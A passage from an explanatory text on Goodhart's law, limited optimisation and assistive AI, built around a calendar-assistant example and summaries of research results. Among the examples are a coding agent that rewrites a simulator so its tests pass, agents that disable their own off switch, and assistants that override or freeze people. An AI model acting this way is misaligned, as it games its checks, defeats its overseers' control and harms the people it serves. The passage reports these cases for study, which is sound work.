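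The other remedy is to let the person revise the measure, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine can be wasteful, for example by destroying five hours of company to gain a minute of rest. The only safe response to such a machine is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine gives up omitted goods only when this increases what the measure counts. Then small changes improve welfare if the measure includes the attributes that currently matter most at the margin.

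At three hours of rest, welfare rises at a rate of about 0.29 per extra hour of rest and about 0.17 per extra hour with friends, so a measure of rest is the right one to use. At six hours both rates are about 0.20, and the user should stop the assistant or change its measure. If the assistant moves one hour a week to rest and she reviews the result every Sunday, she can catch the turning point. If it moves two hours a week and she looks only after four weeks, she has 11 hours of rest and a welfare of 4.32, which is lower than when she started. The guarantee requires the machine to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and to accept their revisions. The off-switch game addressed the second requirement.

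Combining the two remedies converges on the best possible state if returns never increase, but neither remedy is sure to reach it alone. At each review, the person puts the attributes with the highest and lowest current marginal value into the measure, and the machine trades these off while holding everything else fixed. The person therefore has to know at every review which attributes those are, which is a lot to expect.

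### The best-looking action

A measure that leaves nothing out can still contain errors. Suppose that an action's estimated value is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant considers 1,000 possible changes to its user's week and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average that estimate will be about 4.6, while the true value of the chosen action will be about 2.3. The winner of such a contest is usually both a good action and an overrated one. *Photons = Tokens* states the general rule: if *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the true value, then a share *ρ*² of the apparent gain is real. Here *ρ*² is one half. (*Photons = Tokens* (2026) calls the remainder "pure gaming", though no one has to be gaming anything.)

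Considering more actions still helps in this case. With a million to choose from, the winner's estimated value would be about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. But the assistant's overestimate would grow from 2.3 to 3.4. If it knows how large its errors usually are, it can correct for this by halving every estimate. Halving doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect whether the assistant asks, because an assistant that accepted the estimate of 4.6 without correcting it would overrate its best action and might be too confident to consult anyone.

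The ranking does change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar action has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. The expected true values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar action is better. An assistant that picked the larger estimate would choose the unfamiliar action, and it would tend to do so whenever it had little experience of the options.

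Errors may also depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study bell curves with true values of variance *a*, errors of variance *b* and a covariance of *c* between them. For very high scores, the true value is on average a fixed fraction of the score:

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

If the true values vary more than the errors, this fraction is positive, and choosing actions with higher scores keeps raising the expected true value. The paper calls this case benign, although the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring actions falls to zero. Suppose instead that the errors vary more and are largest for the worst actions, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, so an action with a score of 4 has an expected true value of −1. An assistant that overrates cancellations most when they damage a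 friendship would have errors of this kind.

### Why rare, enormous errors are worse

The frequency of extreme errors matters a great deal. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A sleep tracker left on a bedside table might produce heavy-tailed errors, recording a night of stillness that no real sleeper could match.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for higher and higher scores raises the true value without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have much lighter ones, the expected true value falls back to that of an action chosen without looking at the score. A very high score is then almost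 always the result of an enormous error, so it gives almost no information about the action's true value.

If the errors in the calendar example follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has very heavy tails, the action with the highest estimate out of 1,000 typically has an estimated value of several hundred but an expected true value of less than 0.01.

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, because a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift and no real improvement. For example, a model could behave as before except in one answer per million, whose score is too high by a billion. This would raise the average score by a thousand but barely increase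 the penalty, because the change is so rare.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and of 30,000 random strings, mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's results on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring texts found only modest scores, on texts the chatbot would almost never write. These results are reassuring about the two models, but they don't show that other sources of reward would give similar results, or that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent.

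Any measure with a maximum score avoids this failure, so ratings on a seven-point scale are safer than an unbounded count of minutes or messages. However, those ratings can still leave out parts of welfare such as friendship.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation harmful, not just useless. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the largest errors tend to occur on the least valuable actions, and the true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail of the errors is somewhat lighter. A designer therefore cannot predict what will happen from the shape of the tail without some idea of which actions the measure overrates.

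### The case for optimising less

Both kinds of failure get worse when a machine optimises harder, which suggests that it should optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a general argument for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that when a very capable system pursues a fixed measure of outcomes, keeping it above a safety threshold can require a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The designer may be able to describe one safe outcome, but that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

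In one example, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid, and its designers score it on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do none of this, because nobody would accept its code.

The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a variant, knowing the value of one outcome reveals the values of all similar outcomes in its group, but nothing about those in other groups. Human values have more structure than that, so much less information may be required in practice.

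Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that even when the designer can communicate very little, optimising some measure to some limited degree improves on the starting point. For the calendar user, the right amount is three more hours of rest. But the theorem only shows that a right amount exists, and an assistant that knows nothing about her friends cannot find it.

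### Picking at random from the good options

The best-known rule for limited optimisation is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It needs a base distribution, which describes ordinary behaviour, such as how often a careful human assistant would make each possible change to a calendar. The quantilizer works as follows:

1. Take the actions in the base distribution and rank them by estimated value.
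2. Keep the top fraction *q*, where each action counts in proportion to how often it ordinarily occurs.
3. Choose one of these at random, again in proportion to how often it ordinarily occurs.

No action can then be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. It follows that, for any kind of harm, however badly the measure overlooks it,

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of ordinary behaviour}$$

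If a human assistant would wreck a friendship once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of those decisions would do so at most once in 1,000. A machine that always picks the highest-scoring option might do so every time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the research institute that employed her, quantilizing is also optimal among rules that limit harm in this way.

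The drawback is that the machine passes over actions that look better. In the example with bell-curve errors, a random pick from the top tenth has a true value of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best-looking of 1,000 actions. The result is different with Cauchy errors.

| Rule | Limit on harm, compared with ordinary behaviour | True value, bell-curve errors | True value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
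| Ordinary behaviour | 1 times | 0 | 0 |
| Random pick from the top half | 2 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 10 times | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Random pick from the top hundredth | 100 times | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 2.3 | under 0.01 |

When the assistant's errors have light tails, each tenfold increase in risk brings a smaller improvement than the last. With heavy-tailed errors, the mildest selection in the table is the most useful. A designer who does not know which kind of errors the assistant makes can therefore lose about half the achievable value by selecting mildly when the tails are light, or almost all of it by selecting strongly when they are heavy.

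Random choice also protects against a few faulty readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that tries every state and then settles in one picked at random from those with a high observed reward. Suppose 95 states have accurate high readings and five have high readings only because of a faulty sensor. The agent then has a 5 per cent chance of settling in a bad state. If the faulty sensor also gives the highest readings, an agent that maximised observed reward would be certain to settle in a bad state.

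### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If people often do something harmful, ten times their average harm may be intolerable. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very large good or bad effects. The good effects may make ordinary behaviour acceptable on balance, but the guarantee limits only harm, so a quantilizer could lose the good effects while keeping the bad ones.

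Repetition is a more serious problem for an assistant. Suppose a human assistant would cancel choir rehearsal one week in ten, and cancelling has the highest estimated value. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will then cancel every week. The user can miss one rehearsal without harm, but she loses her place in the choir if she misses five in a row. In any given five weeks, the human assistant has a one in 100,000 chance of cancelling all five rehearsals, while the quantilizer is certain to. Each weekly choice stays within the quantilizer's limit of ten times the human probability, but the risk over five weeks is 100,000 times higher. If it quantilized over plans for the whole five weeks instead, the tenfold limit would apply to the chance of missing all five rehearsals, which would be at most one in 10,000. This works only if the designer knows over what period the harm builds up.

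The online essay *when to use quantilization* shows how the best policy depends on what the measure might have missed. If it can only have missed harms, and the harms of ordinary behaviour are small on average, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, although the best choice of *q* may be plain imitation. If no missed harm can exceed a known limit, the machine may do better to maximise and accept the loss. If the measure may have missed large benefits as well as large harms, only imitating ordinary behaviour is safe, because a quantilizer might select against the hidden benefits. The essay also explains that a maximiser with a penalty for unusual actions is no substitute for a quantilizer, because it will still tend to settle on one action, which could be the one with unlimited hidden harm.

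The assumption that ordinary harms are small seems reasonable for an assistant that manages a calendar, since human assistants rarely do anything terrible with one. It would be harder to defend for an assistant that manages its user's medicines.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer could also let the machine maximise its objective but penalise it for disturbing the world. It is hard to define a disturbance without listing everything that matters. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation, which measures disturbance by how much an action changes the machine's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a machine that avoids large changes to its abilities will tend not to break it, even if the designer never mentioned vases.

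The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the machine could do at that goal in future if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The machine then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *R* is the reward for its task and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a machine that expected someone to switch it off would have a free hand to prevent this, since staying on only adds to what it can do.

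Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a trap that the reward did not cover. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The full version of the method, which used randomly generated auxiliary goals, avoided all five traps.

Three versions, each with one feature changed, failed in different ways. When the penalty covered only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off switch. Another version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to be destroyed so that the world would match that baseline. A third compared the world with its starting state and blocked a pallet that was meant to keep moving. An assistant built on that comparison might treat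 every new appointment as a disturbance and try to return the diary to its earlier state.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in a harder setting, the game SafeLife. The agent earns rewards for building or removing patterns of cells, and the researchers count how much it disturbs unrelated green patterns. The method used a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration.

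| Task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Building, simplest version | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty for any change to the grid led to fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but its agent usually earned no reward in the task where new cells appear. The new method worked better when the environment changed on its own. But its benefits were uneven, and the tests mostly used the same environments the agents had trained in.

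The weight *λ* is hard to set. In the grid worlds, an agent with *λ* above 1 never finished its task, and in SafeLife a high enough *λ* made the agent stop moving. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method gives no principled way to choose the weight and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

A further problem for an assistant that serves a person is that the penalty measures what the machine can still achieve, which may have little to do with what its user has lost. If the assistant cancels a farewell dinner, its own ability to schedule things next month is almost unchanged, but the user has missed something that will not happen again. The penalty would reflect this loss if the auxiliary goals involved the user's friendships, but choosing such goals requires some of the knowledge that random goals were supposed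 to make unnecessary. A plain rule against changing any appointment with another person would protect the dinner more reliably, but a designer would have to think of that rule in advance.

### Whether several measures are safer than one

Adding measures helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose the assistant averages four estimates of each action's value, with independent bell-curve errors of the same size as before. The best-looking of 1,000 actions has a true value of about 2.9, compared with 2.3 using one estimate and 3.2 using perfect estimates. But a user's sleep data, messages and survey answers may all reflect the same bad fortnight. If half of the error variance is common to all the estimates, averaging four gives a true value of about 2.5, and averaging an unlimited number would give only 2.6.

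Averaging measures does not help when their errors are Cauchy-distributed, because the average of several independent Cauchy errors is as erratic as a single one. Taking the median would help, since one extreme error cannot move it far. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how to combine measures so that they withstand optimisation.

Adding measures helps with omission only if they cover what was missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies however many measures there are, as long as the set is still incomplete. If the calendar assistant gains a measure of time with friends, the set in the example is complete, but the assistant now has to weigh rest against time with friends. Suppose it maximises 2√*x* + √*y*, giving rest twice the weight it deserves. It will choose 9.6 hours of rest and 2.4 with friends, and her welfare will be 4.65. That is much higher than the 3.46 she gets when the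 assistant ignores her friends, but slightly lower than if it had left her week alone.

The result is worse if the measures count plain hours. At the start, an hour of rest is worth 0.29 and an hour with friends 0.17, so these are the correct weights. If the assistant keeps them fixed, its score rises each time it moves another hour to rest. It ends at 12 hours of rest and a welfare of 3.46, the same result as if it had never measured time with friends. The weights have to change as the user's week changes, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on regular reviews.

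Giving even a small weight to the wrong thing can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay in a state that is a means to its goal but slightly harmful in itself, or pursue the goal and then spend a long time in a state that earns nothing. If the measure gives the means just a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying there scores better on average, so the agent never pursues the goal. Similarly, an empty evening is a means to rest, and an assistant rewarded slightly for each one might keep clearing its user's calendar even if the user slept no better.

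Recent proposals for measuring how AI affects human flourishing require the same choice of weights. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, combine physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being in a weighted sum. They say the weights need public debate and testing, and that the result is not ready to serve as a reward function for an AI system. They also want safeguards to stop gains in one dimension from hiding serious losses in another, which a weighted sum alone allows.

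One way to do this is to use a geometric mean, which for two quantities is the square root of their product. Ruan and colleagues cite a benchmark that does this for chatbot answers. The geometric mean of the calendar user's hours is 5.2 at the start, 6 for an even split and 0 if she never sees her friends, so maximising it would lead to the best week. This works here because she values rest and company equally. Maximising the mean would push someone who needs far more rest than company towards the same even split.

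Setting a minimum for each dimension requires less knowledge, though it protects only the dimensions someone has thought to include. If the assistant may pursue rest only as long as its user keeps at least three hours with friends, the worst it can do is return her to a welfare of 4.73. She can set that limit without working out how much sleep a friendship is worth, and doesn't have to revise it every time her week changes.

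## Simulated machines that obey, infer or keep options open

A user might tell her assistant to leave her at least three hours a week with friends, and the assistant might later estimate that two hours would be better for her. Here the person gives an order and the machine decides whether to obey, whereas in the off-switch game the machine made a proposal and the person answered. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this situation to find out when disobedience helps the person who gave the order.

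### Orders as evidence

In each round the person sees ten possible actions and orders one of them. The machine then carries out that action or a different one. Ten numbers, called features, describe each action; for an evening they might include hours of rest, time with friends and distance travelled. The person gives each feature a weight, and the value of an action is the weighted sum

$$R(a) = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \dots + \theta_{10}\phi_{10}(a)$$

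where the *φ*s are the features and the *θ*s are the weights. Only the person knows the weights. The simulation draws weights and features at random from standard bell curves. The person is noisily rational with a noise parameter of 2, so when choosing between two actions they order the better one 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 4 more, and 62 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more.

A blindly obedient machine carries out every order. The alternative is a machine that treats orders as evidence about the weights, estimates them by inverse reinforcement learning and does whatever is best by its estimate. Milli and colleagues compare the two with a pair of measures. If *o*ₙ is the order in round *n* and *a*ₙ is what the machine does, then

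$$\text{obedience} = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \text{autonomy advantage} = E[R(a_n) - R(o_n)]$$

The autonomy advantage is the average extra value the person gets because the machine used its own judgement. It is zero for a machine that always obeys, so a machine can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The central theorem is that if the machine's prior and its model of the person are both correct, and it picks the action with the highest expected value, its advantage over simply obeying is never negative. Obeying is one of the machine's options, so the option it rates highest must be at least as good on average. Blind obedience is the best policy only when the person is perfectly rational.

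The gain comes from pooling orders. Suppose the calendar user orders the better of two kinds of evening 73 per cent of the time. If she faces the same choice three times, the option she orders most often is the better one 82 per cent of the time. Features allow the machine to pool orders even when the choices differ.

As the machine receives more orders, its estimate approaches the true weights, until it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. Erratic people eventually gain the most from such a machine, but they wait longer because their orders are poorer evidence of those weights.

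### When a feature is missing

All this assumes that the machine knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues then tested machines given too many features or too few. A machine with irrelevant extra features still did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more often than a machine with the right features. A machine with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could leave the person worse off than a machine that always obeyed.

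A small example shows why a missing feature causes disobedience. On Thursday the calendar user can stay at home, go to dinner and leave early, or stay until the end. She orders the assistant to plan for leaving early. If its model includes only rest, no weight on rest makes that option best, because someone who values rest should stay at home and someone who dislikes it should stay until the end. The assistant will therefore override her whatever weight it estimates. If its model also included time with friends, it could explain the order, and a few irrelevant features would give it more ways to do so. Carey's counterexamples to deference also depend on errors in the machine's model.

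A machine can also estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the orders it has heard most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the weights are bounded, such a machine can follow any first order that some set of weights would justify. The theoretically optimal machine starts from a prior and may refuse that order because the prior outweighs it. A wrong noise parameter can also cause the optimal machine to choose the wrong action, but the maximum likelihood machine still acts correctly, because doubling the assumed noise doubles every estimated weight and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

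These properties provide a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it calculates what it would have done with that order as its only evidence. If its list of features is adequate, this action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the machine treats its list as wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its estimate. In the simulations, this machine did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

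A machine that lacked just one of the ten features would still pass the test, because nine features are enough, barring coincidences, for some set of weights to make any one of the ten actions best. Such an omission would usually do little damage in the simulation, where no feature tends to matter more than another, but a real user might care more about the missing feature than about all the rest.

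*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops a similar idea for a robot arm that people guide by hand. The robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain what the person did, and learns less from a correction that none of them explains. In trials with people, this helped the robot recognise input that it couldn't explain. But the robot can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, and if its set of hypotheses is rich enough, it may find some explanation for any input.

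Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The advice to favour obedience for now has better support, because the theorem in favour of disobedience holds only if the machine's model is correct, and their simulations show how an incorrect model can make disobedience harmful.

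### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger version of this problem. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Theirs is set in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores +1 and each incorrect one −1, whoever makes it.

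The assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at every position in the grid and predicts the person's next action. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves and averages their scores over these probabilities. A move that is correct with probability *p* has an immediate expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is positive when the move is more likely right than wrong. The assistant can therefore dig out a foundation while knowing little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to add decorations. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

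A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from the score, largely failed. Most early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. After tuning, it built about 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero working with the same simulated person. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to do the work itself.

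They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common commercial designs. One predicts what the builder will do next, as code-completion tools do. The other starts from the same predictions and then learns to imitate an expert human helper. All of them worked with a simulated builder:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
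| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen real people then built a house in four ways: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

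To train such an assistant, the researchers needed a simulated builder, and they tried eight. Two were close to rational, one of them an approximation of the noisily rational model. Both completed at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people, and both predicted people's actions badly. The assistants trained with them were the least helpful when paired with other simulated builders. The best simulated builders combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. These results are also a reason for caution about the simulations of obedience, which assume a noisily rational person because that makes proofs easier, though the model matched real builders poorly here.

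The Minecraft assistant cannot ask questions. It acts, watches and lets the person correct it, which works because anyone can remove a misplaced block in one move. A calendar assistant that guessed this way about a farewell dinner could not undo a wrong guess.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add questions to the game and apply it to assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of a question with its burden on the user, much as Dong and colleagues' agent does. A language model lists several things the user might mean, weights them by how well they fit the conversation and simulates the user's answers. Unlike most earlier methods, REVOIR also evaluates acting first and letting the user correct the result.

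In household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When corrections were easy, it often found no benefit in asking rather than acting and being corrected. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked for less clarification as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. Language models played the users in all these tests.

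### Helping without estimating what the person wants

If a missing feature can make inference harmful, a designer might give up inference and have the machine increase the person's ability to bring about whatever they choose. Researchers call this ability empowerment. In its usual definition, the empowerment of a person in situation *s* is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

where *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S*_T is the situation afterwards, *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the actions determine the result, and the maximum is over ways *p* of choosing the actions. In a simple world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. The robot should open two of them. A third is too small for the person,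 and the fourth leads to a place they can already reach, so opening either would add nothing.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a goal. The results for a person trapped in the centre were:

| What the assistant does | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
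| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when its short list of candidate goals included the right one. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no evidence of its mistake, so neither made further progress. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have cleared the block without inferring why it mattered.

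Du and colleagues also tested a rough version of empowerment with 20 people who were learning to land a simulated spacecraft. An automatic copilot shared the controls but could not see the landing site. Participants landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that also received a reward for empowerment. The second copilot helped more because it kept the craft slow and stable. When that reward was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot's attempts to land and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere.

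Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the method to more complicated settings. They measure how much the person's actions affect the future given how that person actually behaves, and call this effective empowerment. They prove that for a long enough horizon

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where *β* is the person's rationality parameter and *J* is the reward they obtain on average over all the goals they might have. Raising empowerment therefore raises a floor under this average. The proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are not, and nobody lives out an average of them.

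Myers and colleagues built an assistant that tries to maximise a person's options. They tested it in the cooking game Overcooked, where it helped a cook played by a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the main danger of maximising options. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, for example, so such an assistant might try to stop them having one.

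The calendar assistant could make the same mistake every week. If its user can spend Thursday evening in four different ways, she has two bits of empowerment. Once she has promised to attend a farewell dinner and intends to keep the promise, she has none, so an assistant that maximised her options would discourage the promise. The effective version has a further problem, because a fully predictable action carries no information. If she goes to choir every Tuesday because she loves it, the measure gives her the same score as someone with no choice.

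Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this feature of the measure to code-completion assistants. From each program, they trained a language model on only the longest next stretch of code that another model could predict. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. With simulated programmers, one assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the strongest alternative.

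Eighteen real programmers then compared this assistant with an untrained model that made short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, but the programmers accepted a larger share of them, 8.1 per cent against 6.2 per cent, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

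Stopping at decisions is an appealing rule that requires no estimate of the programmer's welfare. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take an action automatically whenever the person would predictably take it. But predictability is an imperfect sign that a decision is unimportant. Acting automatically is probably harmless for boilerplate code, but a calendar user who always accepts her mother's invitations might still want to accept them herself.

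### Other people's options

In most of these experiments, only the user has a stake in what the assistant does. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the grid and measured whether an assistant that helped the user left the bystander with less control than one that acted at random. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't meet.

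Bystanders lost control in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's goal and abilities. The rate was highest for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. An assistant with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, perhaps because its calculations already accounted for the bystander's movements. In another layout the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner.

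In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that control in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user did noticeably worse, and somebody had to decide how much each person's control should count. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone's power over a wide range of possible goals and penalises inequality. It makes the weighting explicit, but a designer still has to choose the parameters.

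### What a simulated person leaves out

Simulations are useful for finding failures. One simulated person stuck beside a block is enough to prove that goal inference can trap someone. But simulations are much weaker evidence that an assistant will help real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, when they trained general-purpose chat assistants on two kinds of simulated user. One was a language model told to play a user, the most common method, and the other was a model trained on what people had typed to chatbots.

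Training raised an assistant's score with the role-playing user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In a study of writing tasks with 283 real people, the same assistant won only 51 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version, so the improvement did not carry over. The assistant trained on realistic users won 58 per cent. Using a larger model to play the user did not help significantly. Role-playing models write clear, cooperative messages, whereas people leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get annoyed.

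Testing a trained assistant with simulated users can also give misleading results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. In maths tutoring and document writing, ratings from simulated users based on profiles of real ones had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements. That may be good enough for choosing which assistants to test on people,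 but a rank correlation does not measure how often an assistant will fail.

Simulations would still have limits even if they imitated people better. A programmer gives each simulated person a goal, so the machine always has a right answer to find, whereas there may be no right answer about Joe's choice between cake and fruit. Yang's bystanders never changed their behaviour after an assistant blocked them, but a real colleague would complain or start booking rooms early. The trials with real people avoid some of these problems, but researchers still chose the participants' goals, which were to copy a given house, land at a marked site or solve a set programming problem. The trials therefore measured how well a machine helped people reach those goals, not whether reaching them was good for the participants.

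## Controlled experiments on AI advice, approval and well-being

Two of the methods discussed so far assume that people's approval is good evidence of their welfare. Developers train chatbots on the answers people prefer, and an assistant that seeks confirmation treats a "yes" as evidence that its proposal would help. But it is hard for people to tell whether advice about a job or a marriage was good for them. Researchers can test this assumption by recording what people think of an AI's advice and then measuring how they are doing days or weeks later.

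### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Most participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot had eight versions, which differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, whether they gave concrete advice and whether they could see personal information the participant had provided. A ninth group, for comparison, talked to the same model about a hobby.

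Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. People were about as likely to follow advice that was consequential or hard to reverse as advice about small matters. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

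Participants also answered questionnaires about mood, sleep, anxiety, physical symptoms and satisfaction with life, which the researchers combined into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the groups had no detectable difference in scores, and the estimate was precise enough to make more than a very small benefit unlikely.

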